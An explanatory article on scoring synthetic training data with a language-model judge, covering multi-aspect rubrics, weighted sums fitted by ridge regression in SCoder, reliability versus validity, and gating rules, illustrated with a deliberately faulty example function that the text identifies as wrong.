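# Scoring training data with a language-model judge: several integer ratings, one quality score, and how far it can be trusted

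## What it means to score training data with a language model

Scoring training data with a language model is a way to choose the examples another language model will learn from. A developer prompts a model to rate each candidate example, in whole numbers, on properties such as correctness or difficulty. A rule, often a weighted sum, combines these ratings into a single score, and the developer trains only on the examples that score well. Developers need a method like this because models now write training examples far faster than people can read them.

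### Fine-tuning and the surplus of examples

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The result can continue almost any document, but it does not dependably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on material that shows the wanted behaviour. Often that material consists of instruction examples, each of which pairs a task (a question, a request, a programming problem) with a response. For a task x and a response made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ (words or pieces of words), training adjusts the model so as to lower the quantity

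−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the model gives each token of the response, given the task and the tokens before it. The task serves as context, and the strongest learning signal comes from predicting the response, as Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) note in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the response is right. A wrong solution pulls the model toward wrong solutions just as a right one pulls it toward right ones.

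People can write instruction examples, but slowly. In their survey *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs*, Chen, Arthur and colleagues (2024) describe writing programming examples as expensive and the quality as uneven, because programmers differ in skill. They add that there is little to collect for less popular programming languages. Developers have therefore turned to models to write both the problems and the solutions. According to the same survey, Meta used 2.7 million synthetic examples to develop the coding ability of its Llama 3.1 models. Even at two minutes per example, which is little time to check a program, one reviewer would need 90,000 hours, or about fifty working years, to check them all.

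Much of such a pool is not worth training on. *T-SHIRT* (2025), a paper on data selection, says that synthetic collections often contain noise and near-repetitions. Its main example of quality mattering more than quantity is LIMA, a model that performed strongly after fine-tuning on only 1,000 hand-picked examples. A thousand examples will not teach a model everything, and the Llama developers evidently thought millions were worth having, but LIMA's result gave developers a reason to look for the good examples in a pool before paying to train on all of it.

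### What a judge receives and returns

A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to rate an example. The prompt contains the example and, usually, a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing output. A rubric for training data lists the aspects, or properties that the judge rates separately, and defines what a low or high rating on each one means. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024), a survey of data selection, writes the score as G(I, p), where I is the example, p is the prompt with its grading scheme, and G covers both the judge's answer and the extraction of a number from it. Because the score depends on the prompt as well as the example, rewording the rubric can change the score of the same example.

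Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of integers, or None if there is no such value. A model proposes this response:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    """Return the second-largest distinct value, or None."""
    if len(nums) < 2:
        return None
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

On the list [3, 9, 4] the function correctly returns 4. On [5, 5, 3] it returns 5, and the right answer is 3, because the code never removes repeated values. A developer sends the task and the response to a judge and asks for a short reason, followed by an integer from 0 to 9 on each of three aspects. A good judge would point out the repeated values in its reason and might then return these ratings:

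| Aspect | Question in the rubric | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the response do what the task asks? | 5 |
| Correctness | Is the code free of errors? | 3 |
| Clarity | Is the code easy to read? | 8 |

The plain average of the three ratings is about 5.3. If the developer counts correctness twice, the quality score drops to 4.75. With a cut-off at 5, this faulty function would enter the training set under the plain average but not under the weighted one. Prompts used in practice are longer than this one. In *SCoder*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ask for ten such integers.

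### Grading data and grading models

Much of the research on judges is about grading finished models rather than scoring training data. A judge marks many answers from each model, and the models are compared by their average marks. Single mistakes matter little because, if the errors are independent, the error of an average over n answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge with mediocre accuracy on single responses can still rank models very accurately if its errors are not concentrated on particular models. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), an early study of judges on mathematics problems, similarly advises trusting judges to compare models but not relying fully on any single verdict, even though its judges were often right more than 80% of the time.

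The judge's verdict on each example decides whether the target model, the model that the developer will fine-tune, trains on it. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 examples are faulty, and the judge passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones. It then passes 72,000 sound examples and 4,000 faulty ones, reducing the share of faulty examples from 20% to about 5%. The effect of the remaining 4,000 on the target model depends on what they have in common. Unrelated errors push its training in many different directions, but if all 4,000 are solutions that mishandle repeated values, the model learns to mishandle repeated values.

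The second case may be more common than developers would like. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks wrong answers it agrees with as correct. The effect was especially clear for models from the judge's own provider. The experiment graded models, but the same mechanism applies to scoring training data. A developer who uses one family of models both to write examples and to judge them should expect the faults that the judge misses to be the ones that the family shares.

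A judge can also wrongly reject good examples. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked five models whether the code met the requirement. The models frequently rejected correct code, and they made more errors when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair. When selecting training data, rejecting a good example is less harmful than accepting a bad one, since a developer with a large pool has good examples to spare. It becomes more harmful when the judge keeps rejecting the same kind of example, because the target model is then never trained on that kind.

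A judge of finished models succeeds if it agrees with people or with an answer key, but a judge of training data succeeds if the target model improves, which nobody can tell from the example alone. Necula and colleagues call "data quality" underspecified and define it as usefulness in training under a fixed budget. They sorted examples by a measure, cut the sorted list into three parts with equal numbers of tokens, fine-tuned a separate model on each part, and compared how well the models learned. They tried four simple measures on two models and two datasets. The most dependable was the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt, which did better than a measure of how closely response and prompt matched in meaning. They ran each training once, with a single random seed, and none of the four measures was a judge's rating, so the result is no evidence against judges. It does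 suggest that an example's value for training can differ from how a careful reader would rate it.

### Threshold, ranking, best of several

The simplest way to use a score is to keep every example that scores at least some threshold k. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) used a model to rate candidate pairs on a five-point scale and kept those that scored k or higher. This method depends on the absolute value of the score, so if a new version of the judge gives every example one point more, weaker examples pass the threshold. *TACOS* (2025) criticises thresholding, arguing that a judge that rates examples one at a time applies inconsistent standards and inflates its scores.

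With ranking, the developer sorts the pool by score and keeps the top part, however high or low its scores are. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes this procedure on pools of 52,002 and 63,655 examples, though it uses a calculated importance value instead of a judge's rating. Adding a point to every example's score doesn't change which examples are kept, but adding a point only to examples of one kind of task still does. Whole-number ratings add another problem, because thousands of examples can share the rating at the cutoff.

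The third use is to take the best of several candidates. A developer has a model write a number of responses to one task, or a number of problem-solution pairs from one snippet of code (fifteen in SCoder), and keeps only the one with the highest score. Write the score of candidate i for task x as

S(x, i) = m(x) + e(x, i),

where m(x) is the average score of all the candidates for that task and e(x, i) is the amount by which this candidate departs from it. Ranking a whole pool uses both terms. Choosing among candidates for one task uses only e, and a judge can be much better at m than at e.

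Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the gap for choosing among answers, without training a model on them. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, which many developers would accept, but at only 0.27 after prompt averages were removed. Picking the top-scored response gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would give. Ties were part of the problem. The judge could use any number from 0 to 100 but used only about twenty of them, and it gave two responses to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons. In Landesberg's example, four candidates have true values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random, so the expected value is about 0.74 and the best candidate is missed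 three times out of four.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently the judge gives the same example the same score. Validity is how well the score measures what it is meant to measure, which here is the example's value for training. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random errors, which change from one run to the next, as a problem of reliability, and systematic errors, which recur in every run, as a problem of validity.

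A rating can be stable and still wrong, as the function for the second-largest value shows. Suppose a judge never considers lists with repeated values and gives the function 9 out of 9 for correctness in each of ten runs. Averaging the runs does not correct the rating, because averaging reduces only random error, and these ratings have none.

Real judges show the same combination. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 judges pick the better of two responses, shown in both orders. A judge with no preference for a position would pick the first response half the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, but their rates of picking the first response differed from one half by 0.19 and 0.13. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven judges whether a scientific claim went beyond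 its evidence, and tested how edits to the text affected their verdicts. When an edit changed only the wording, the verdict correctly stayed the same about 94% of the time. When an edit made the claim broader or more certain, so that the verdict should have changed, it changed only about 32% of the time.

A test can also be valid for one use and invalid for another. The professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which Sireci and Benítez (2023) follow in *Evidence for Test Validation*, define validity as how well research and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score for a particular use. Showing that a judge agrees well with people about which of two chatbot answers is better therefore does not show that it can select good training data. Even perfectly accurate correctness ratings would be a poor guide to training value if the target model could already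 solve every problem in the pool.

### From one rating to several

In 2023 a judge of training data typically gave one overall rating, as in AlpaGasus, for which ChatGPT graded each example from 0 to 5. A single number doesn't show what is wrong with an example that gets a 2, or whether a 4 reflects sound code or merely tidy code. The rubric survey by Chen and colleagues traces a wider move, beginning around that time, from overall verdicts to separate criteria. It gives reasons such as that one number collapses several judgments into a coarse signal, while explicit criteria are easier to interpret, check and apply consistently. Separate criteria do not guarantee finer distinctions, though. The Flask dataset, also from 2023, used twelve, from logical correctness to conciseness, and *Prometheus* (2023) found Flask's scores extremely skewed toward 5. With several ratings per example, the developer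 must also decide how much each rating should count before sorting the pool.

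## One method step by step: ten ratings and a fitted weighted sum

SCoder is a family of code-writing models from researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, Peking University and the Chinese company Meituan. Zhang and colleagues published the method behind it in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. To avoid paying for a large commercial model to write all the training examples, they taught small open models to write them, partly by training those models on their own best output. A judge's ratings help determine which output counts as best. Zhang and colleagues estimated the weight of each rating from training experiments rather than choosing it by hand.

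### Fifteen candidates for each snippet

Zhang and colleagues started with Python functions from public code. They kept those that have a written description and return a value, and removed near-duplicates and functions with syntax errors. A small model, which they call a synthesizer, takes one function and generates a programming problem inspired by it, along with a solution. They prompt the synthesizer to analyse the problem, give the code and then explain it.

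Three open models served as synthesizers: Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder (sizes in billions of parameters). Each first trained on 10,000 examples written by GPT-4o, spread evenly over ten kinds of programming problem. Two rounds of self-training followed. In each round, the synthesizer wrote new examples and then trained on the ones a selection procedure kept, which numbered 20,000 in the first round and 40,000 in the second.

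The synthesizer generates fifteen candidate problem-solution pairs for each snippet. Zhang and colleagues drew three pairs from each of five checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. They used a temperature of 0.2, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At 0.2 a single model tends to repeat itself, so the five checkpoints probably supply much of the variety. Each candidate can have a different problem as well as a different solution, so a candidate can win because its code is cleaner or because its problem is harder.

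The candidate with the highest quality score goes on to a second filter, which compares its effect on a model's parameters with the effect of GPT-4o's examples. The pairs that pass this filter are used to train the synthesizer. The finished synthesizer then generates 60,000 new examples to train the code-writing model. Zhang and colleagues don't describe scoring these examples. The ratings therefore affect the code-writing model only indirectly, through the synthesizer's training.

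### Ten ratings for each candidate

The prompt tells the judge that it is responsible for training a code model and asks it to rate each pair by its value for that purpose. Ratings run from 0, the worst, to 9, the best, without decimals. The judge must write its reason before its numbers. It must also disregard the subject area of the problem, any text in languages other than English, and whether the content will go out of date. The rubric lists ten aspects:

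| Aspect | What the judge rates |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether problem and solution match and are correct |
| Relevance | Whether they have to do with computing |
| Difficulty | Whether they are challenging enough |
| Code exist | Whether the problem or the solution contains code |
| Code correctness | Whether the code has syntax errors or faulty logic |
| Code standardization | Variable names, indentation and good practice |
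| Code clarity | How easy the code is to follow, including names, comments and style |
| Code comments | Whether there are comments, and whether they help |
| Easy to learn | Educational value for a student of basic coding |
| Composite score | Overall quality, weighing the other nine by importance |

The wording of the rubric suggests that the aspects are related, although Zhang and colleagues call them independent. Consistency covers whether the pair is correct as well as whether its parts match, so a faulty program can lose points under both consistency and code correctness, as the faulty second-largest function should. Variable names count under standardization and clarity, and comments count under clarity and their own heading. Hard problems score high on difficulty but low on easy to learn. For example, a demanding problem about network routing deserves a 9 for difficulty and perhaps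 a 2 for its use to a beginner. The relative weights of these two aspects therefore affect how hard the selected problems are.

The tenth rating is a composite rating, the judge's own overall verdict, and it enters the sum as if it were one more aspect. Suppose the judge arrives at it by weighing the other nine ratings x₁, …, x₉ with some private weights v₁, …, v₉. If the composite then gets the weight w₁₀ in the quality score, the total weight of aspect z is

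w_z + w₁₀v_z.

Including the composite rating in the weighted sum counts every aspect a second time, in unrecorded proportions that depend on the judge. The composite adds information only where it reflects something the other nine ratings miss.

Two of the aspects, relevance and containing code, can do little to separate the candidates. Each candidate starts from a Python function and the prompt requires code, so nearly all of them should get top marks on both. If all fifteen candidates have the same rating on an aspect, it cannot change the winner, whatever its weight.

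The rubric also defines only the two ends of its scale, so it doesn't specify whether a problem that a second-year student could solve in an hour is a 4 or a 7 for difficulty. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), a later paper on rewriting code with language models, has a 0–9 rubric for programming requests that labels five bands. For difficulty, they are trivial (0–2), easy (3–4), moderate (5–6), hard (7–8) and expert (9). The labels are short, and "moderate" is still open to interpretation, but they leave less of the scale for the judge to interpret.

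GPT-4o rated only 10,000 examples. Each of the three small models supplied 2,500 of them, and the other 2,500 came from evol-codealpaca-v1, an open collection of about 110,000 coding examples. Zhang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's ratings, and this scorer rated all the candidates. Otherwise GPT-4o would have had to rate at least 900,000 pairs for each synthesizer, since the two rounds select 20,000 and 40,000 pairs from fifteen candidates per snippet. But the scorer adds a second source of error, because it can misjudge an example that GPT-4o would have rated correctly, and it also inherits GPT-4o's mistakes.

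### Where the rubric came from

Nine of the ten aspects come from Alibaba's Qwen team. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, list the same nine points in the same order and in nearly the same words, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the debt. The composite rating is the only addition. The Qwen team also combined its ratings in a weighted sum,

s = w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ,

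with what the report calls "pre-defined weights". It gives neither their values nor the reasons for them. SCoder's own contribution is therefore the way it finds the weights, since both the list of aspects and the sum already existed.

Besides using the checklist, Hui and colleagues on the Qwen team parsed the code in their examples and dropped any that failed to parse. For self-contained problems they also generated unit tests, small programs that compare a function's output with the expected output, and ran the solutions against them. A single test with the list [5, 5, 3] would expose the faulty second-largest function, even if a judge had rated it highly. In SCoder, Zhang and colleagues checked the syntax of the original snippets but do not describe running the solutions, so the judge's opinion is the only direct check on whether a solution works.

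The wording of "easy to learn" goes back further, to *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In that work, GPT-4 labelled about 100,000 code files by their educational value for a student learning basic coding concepts, and a small classifier trained on those labels filtered a collection of more than 35 million files. A model with 350 million parameters trained on the filtered files solved 17.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of short Python functions, compared with 12.2% after longer training on the unfiltered files. A preference for beginners' material made sense there because a very small model was learning to program from the beginning, using raw files. SCoder applies the same wording to problem-solution pairs for a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can already program, where the benefit is less obvious.

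### From ten integers to one number

The quality score of candidate i is

S_i = w₁x_i1 + w₂x_i2 + … + w₁₀x_i10,

where x_iz is the scorer's rating of that candidate on aspect z, an integer from 0 to 9, and w_z is the weight of the aspect, which can be any real number. Zhang and colleagues give a practical reason for the weights: integer ratings are too coarse to tell good candidates apart. The plain average of ten such ratings can take only 91 different values, since the ratings add up to a whole number between 0 and 90. Fifteen competent answers to the same prompt will crowd into a few of them.

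A smaller example shows how weights break a tie. Suppose the three aspects are consistency, difficulty and comments, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| | Consistency | Difficulty | Comments | Plain average | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7.33 | 7.3 |
| Candidate B | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7.33 | 7.8 |

Both candidates total 22 points, so their plain averages are equal. The weighted sum for A is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.3, and for B it is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.8. B scores higher because its lead in consistency and difficulty counts for more than A's lead in comments. With the weights reversed to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, A would score higher, by 7.6 to 6.9.

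The choice between A and B thus depends only on the weights, and the extra decimal places reflect no new observation of either example. If the weights are wrong, the weighted sum can favor the worse example, whereas a tie in the plain average would leave the choice to chance. Two candidates with the same rating on every aspect get the same score whatever the weights are. Only the proportions between the weights affect the ranking, since doubling every weight doubles every score.

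### Fitting the weights

To find the weights, Zhang and colleagues ran twenty training experiments. In each one, they computed the average rating on each of the ten aspects for a dataset generated by the synthesizers, then fine-tuned a copy of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Base on that dataset. They measured how many problems the fine-tuned model solved in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems with release dates. They then chose the weights that best predicted the twenty benchmark results from the datasets' average ratings.

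Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights using LiveCodeBench problems released between October 2024 and January 2025. The benchmark's documentation, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists 713 problems up to September 2024 and 880 up to January 2025. That leaves about 167 problems for the fitting, so each additional solved problem raises a model's result by 0.6 percentage points. They took their final LiveCodeBench results from the earlier 713 problems, so the final test includes none of the problems used to fit the weights.

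The fitting method is ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. It picks the weights w that minimise

Σₖ (yₖ − w·x̄ₖ)² + λ‖w‖².

Here k runs over the K = 20 experiments. The number yₖ is the LiveCodeBench result of the k-th model, and x̄ₖ is the list of ten average ratings of its training data. The predicted yₖ is w·x̄ₖ, the sum of the ten averages, each multiplied by its weight. The first term is the total squared error of these predictions. In the second term, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ (lambda) is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The larger λ is, the more a large weight must reduce the squared error to lower the sum of the two terms.

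The solution has a closed form. Put the average ratings in a table X with twenty rows, one per experiment, and ten columns, one per aspect, and put the twenty results in a column y. The objective becomes ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖². At the minimum its derivative with respect to w is zero:

−2Xᵀ(y − Xw) + 2λw = 0.

Collecting the terms in w gives (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy, and so

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged, I is the ten-by-ten identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse. The inverse always exists when λ is positive, even if two aspects have identical averages in every dataset. Ordinary regression (λ = 0) has no unique answer in that case. With ten overlapping aspects and only twenty experiments, a penalty like this is a sensible precaution, though it cannot make up for so few data points.

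An example with two aspects and three datasets shows how the penalty affects a choice. Suppose the datasets have average ratings of (7, 6), (8, 5) and (8, 7), and the models trained on them score 16.5, 17 and 19, respectively. The table gives the fitted weights for three values of λ and the resulting scores for two candidates.

| λ | Weights | Candidate rated (9, 4) | Candidate rated (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
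| 0 | 1.50 and 1.00 | 17.5 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 1.38 and 1.06 | 16.6 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 1.05 and 0.82 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

Without a penalty, the weights reproduce all three results exactly and the first candidate wins, but at λ = 10 the second wins. Zhang and colleagues do not report the λ they used, so readers cannot tell how strongly the penalty affected their weights.

The published objective also has no constant term. A regression usually includes one to capture the general level of the results, which leaves the weights to explain only the differences between datasets. Without it, the weights must account for both. When λ is very large, the formula approaches Xᵀy/λ. If the datasets have similar averages, each weight is then roughly proportional to the average rating of its aspect, so an aspect that gets high ratings everywhere would receive a large weight for that reason alone. In the example,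 the ratio of the two weights falls from 1.5 toward 1.28, the ratio of the average ratings.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to differences between whole datasets but used them to choose among fifteen candidates for one snippet. Suppose a stronger synthesizer writes better problems and also happens to write more comments. Well-commented datasets will then produce better models, so comments will get a high weight. But choosing the best-commented of fifteen candidates from one synthesizer may not help, because the comments only indicated which synthesizer wrote the data.

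### What the scoring step added

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing them one at a time. For four benchmarks, they report the percentage of problems that the final code-writing model solves on its first attempt. MBPP, like HumanEval, consists of short Python problems, and BigCodeBench tests whether a model can use software libraries and follow longer instructions.

| Synthesizer and method | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
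|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, full method | 78.7 | 79.1 | 21.4 | 47.4 |
| 7B, without scoring | 72.3 | 76.7 | 19.9 | 45.5 |
| 7B, one checkpoint only | 74.9 | 73.8 | 18.7 | 44.3 |
| 7B, without the second filter | 75.1 | 74.4 | 18.2 | 43.2 |
| 14B, full method | 80.5 | 81.0 | 22.2 | 49.2 |
| 14B, without scoring | 74.9 | 75.8 | 20.8 | 45.1 |
| 14B, one checkpoint only | 75.6 | 74.4 | 20.4 | 46.3 |
| 14B, without the second filter | 76.1 | 74.9 | 20.0 | 44.8 |

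Removing the scoring step lowers the result in all eight comparisons, so scoring very likely had some effect. The loss is largest on HumanEval, at 6.4 points for the 7B synthesizer and 5.6 for the 14B one, and is greater there than the loss from either of the other two removals. On LiveCodeBench, which was used to set the weights, removing the scoring step causes the smallest loss of the three.

The size of the effect is harder to believe. WizardCoder-GPT-4, which has the same base model as SCoder, trained only on the 110,000 examples of evol-codealpaca-v1 and solved 77.4% of HumanEval. SCoder trained on those examples and then on 60,000 more from the synthesizer. With scoring, SCoder beat WizardCoder by 1.3 points using the 7B synthesizer and by 3.1 points using the 14B one. Without scoring, it trailed by 5.1 and 2.5 points. Taken literally, these results mean that adding 60,000 examples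 from a synthesizer trained on unscored output was worse than adding none, at least on HumanEval.

That could be true, because a model trained on its own mistakes may learn to make more of them. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 6.4 points is ten or eleven problems. If the problems were a random sample, a score near 79% would have a standard error of about 3 points. The choice of problems adds less error than that to the difference between two models tested on the same problems, but chance in training also adds variation. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much of the 6.4-point difference is due to chance. They also do not explain how they chose among the fifteen candidates in the version without scoring.

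Removing the whole step also cannot show whether the fitted weights helped, since a plain average might have done as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this separately. They replaced the weighted sum first with the plain average of the ratings and then with the scorer's composite rating, and trained code models on 40,000 examples from the resulting synthesizers. Both replacements gave worse results. They chart the results but don't give the size of the decline in the text, which does say that replacing the second filter with random choice did more harm. This comparison is the only direct evidence for the fitted weights, and it too lacks repeated runs, so if the difference is only a point or two, a second run could reverse the order.

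The method did help models other than the one behind the weights. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data from the 14B synthesizer, and it solved 70.1% of HumanEval, against 65.9% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B did worse than its official counterpart on HumanEval (85.8% against 88.4%) but better on LiveCodeBench (29.4% against 24.7%). All these models are weak by current standards. By September 2026, the best model on *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI, solved 90.5% of the problems, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Weights that suit a model that scores about 20% may not suit one that solves most of the same problems.

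### Unpublished weights and a circular check

Zhang and colleagues do not publish the ten weights, so other developers cannot reuse them and readers cannot see which aspects mattered. Ridge regression can produce negative weights. If "easy to learn" had received one, the method would have favored examples that the judge considered bad for beginners, which would have been worth reporting.

An earlier project shows what published weights can reveal. Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Mining*, fine-tuned 129 models on different mixtures of four datasets, with 1,000 examples per mixture. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting GPT-4's answers to 80 test instructions, and fitted a linear formula by ordinary least squares. Their measures were scores from small automatic evaluators, not a judge's ratings. The fitted formula for the logarithm of the loss, up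 to scale, was

0.0274 − 0.0078R + 0.4421U − 0.3212N − 0.1520C,

where R is the score of a reward model (a model that predicts which answers people prefer), and U, N and C are scores for understandability, naturalness and coherence. A lower loss is better, so the plus sign before U means that more understandable answers count against an example. Few people would have chosen that sign by hand. It may reflect the overlap between U, N and C, which all come from the same evaluator, more than any harm from clear writing.

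Cao and colleagues also tested their formula on data they hadn't used to fit it. The 1,000 best-scoring examples from the OpenOrca collection gave a loss of 0.958 on the original test instructions, against 1.001 for a random 1,000. The best 1,000 from the Dolly collection did no better than a random 1,000 on those instructions (1.043 against 1.041), but did better on a second test set. The formula is public, so other researchers can examine its odd sign and mixed results.

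SCoder's scorer has had less scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues do not report how closely it reproduces GPT-4o's ratings on new examples, or how well either model agrees with experienced programmers. They say only that the synthesizers wrote the twenty datasets, so readers cannot tell how much the average ratings varied. If an aspect's average rating hardly varied across the datasets, the regression would have had almost no information about that aspect's value. Their cost estimate of $263.58 covers 6.5 hours of training the synthesizer on eight processors. It leaves out GPT-4o's 10,000 ratings and the twenty training runs used to fit the weights. A developer refitting the weights for another model would have to pay for those runs again.

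At the end of the paper, Zhang and colleagues compare data quality by having GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo rate 100 examples from the 14B synthesizer and 100 from evol-codealpaca-v1 with the same ten-aspect prompt. The synthesizer's examples averaged higher on all ten aspects, which Zhang and colleagues take as further confirmation of their quality. But the scorer had learned GPT-4o's ratings under that prompt, and the synthesizer had trained for two rounds on the candidates those ratings favoured. So the synthesizer's output should score well with GPT-4o on this rubric even if the rubric had nothing to do with training value. GPT-4 Turbo is a different judge, but it comes from the same company and used the same rubric. Unit tests on both sets of solutions, or ratings by programmers who had never seen the rubric, would have been an independent check.

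## Other ways to turn ratings into one number

Finding SCoder's fitted weights took twenty training runs. A developer can avoid those runs with a simpler rule, such as adding up the ratings, choosing the weights by hand, rejecting whatever fails a minimum requirement, or asking the judge for an overall verdict. Other methods change the rating itself, for example by having the judge rate a text more than once or compare two texts. These methods can each rank the same examples differently.

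### Adding the ratings, with or without weights

The simplest quality score is the sum of the ratings, S = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ. *Aligning the Query Space* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used it on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 general instruction examples. GPT-4o rated each example from 0 to 5 on coherence, accuracy, helpfulness and difficulty. The sum can take only 21 values, so each value has about 2,500 examples on average. A developer who wants the best 1,000 examples may find more than 1,000 tied at the cut-off.

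Dong and colleagues handle ties with a selection step that also considers how similar the examples are. It takes the example with the highest score and then lowers the scores of the others in proportion to their similarity to it. If the first pick scored 18, an example with a score of 17 and a similarity of 0.9 drops to 17 − 0.9 × 18 = 0.8. An unusual example with a score of 12 and a similarity of 0.1 drops only to 10.2, so it is chosen before the other. Training on 512 or 1,000 examples chosen this way matched or beat training on all of Alpaca in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. That count covers two versions of the method, one of which replaces GPT-4o's ratings with a measure computed from the similarities alone, so it is weak evidence on whether the four aspects deserve equal weight.

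A plain sum assumes that a point of difficulty is worth exactly as much as a point of accuracy. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *MDCure*, dropped that assumption and set the weights by hand. They wanted to teach models to combine information from several documents, so they generated questions and answers from groups of related news articles. A scorer trained on GPT-4o's ratings gives each example six decimal numbers, which they rescale to run from 1 to 5. Relevance (R), coherence and factuality (F) and creativity (C) count once. The three aspects that concern work with several documents count twice: integration of context (I), relationships between documents (D) and complexity (K). The quality score is

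S = (R + F + C)/9 + 2(I + D + K)/9.

An example rated 5 on each general aspect and 2 on each multi-document aspect has the same plain average, 3.5, as one rated 3 and 4. Under the MDCure weights, the first scores 3.0 and the second 3.67.

Liu and colleagues compared these weights with equal ones by selecting 12,000 examples under each rule and fine-tuning two models. The results for the larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, were as follows:

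| Selection rule | HotpotQA | WikiHop | Multi-XScience | QMDSCNN | SEAM | ZeroScrolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 30.5 | 39.6 | 95.6 | 79.3 | 7.4 | 23.9 |
| Weights of 1/9 and 2/9 | 44.1 | 45.4 | 94.7 | 82.7 | 8.9 | 25.9 |
| Six equal weights | 41.3 | 43.1 | 88.2 | 68.9 | 8.5 | 25.4 |
| Five equal weights, no creativity | 43.6 | 44.3 | 94.0 | 82.7 | 8.9 | 25.4 |

The hand-set weights beat six equal weights on every benchmark. With the smaller model, FlanT5-Base, they won on five and tied on one, but never by more than 1.8 points. The largest gap in the table, 13.8 points on QMDSCNN, seems more likely to come from an unlucky training run than from the weights. With equal weights, the model scored ten points lower than it did without fine-tuning, but dropping any one of the six aspects and weighting the other five equally brought the score back to at least 80.4. Apart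 from that gap, the hand-set weights have a consistent but modest advantage.

The choice of aspects could matter much more than their weights. FlanT5-Base scored 43.8 on HotpotQA with the hand-set weights and 43.4 with equal weights, but only 14.1 when Liu and colleagues left out the aspect for integration of context.

### Minimum requirements

Under the MDCure weights, an answer whose factuality rating drops from 5 to 1 because it contradicts its documents loses 0.44 points from its score. Two extra points on the complexity rating fully offset that loss. Any weighted sum with positive weights lets a high rating on one criterion offset a low rating on another, so good style can make up for a wrong answer. The faulty second-largest function cleared a cut-off of 5 this way because its code was tidy.

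A gate is a minimum that an example must reach whatever its other ratings are. If the minimum for correctness is 5, the function fails with its 3, however clear it is. A weighted sum always ranks a more correct example above a less correct one only if one point of correctness adds more to the score than all the other aspects combined can. With two other aspects rated from 0 to 9, each with a weight of 1, correctness would need a weight above 18. The other two ratings would then affect the order only of examples with equal correctness.

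Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, used gates and points together. Their pipeline, a recent one and very large, expanded 14 million questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia into 71 million. The judges are two open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The filter begins with three pass-or-fail checks: the question must not give away the answer, the answer must be objective and verifiable, and it must be correct. The rubric survey by Chen and colleagues calls yes-or-no criteria of this sort "atomic", because the judge decides whether something holds and not how much of it there is. An example that fails any check is out. The judges rate the others on five aspects, for a total of up to 12 points:

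| Aspect | Points |
|---|---|
| Educational significance | 0–4 |
| Specific, concrete question | 0–2 |
| Sound logic within the question | 0–2 |
| Answer follows from the question | 0–2 |
| Relevant knowledge points that form a complete chain of reasoning | 0–2 |

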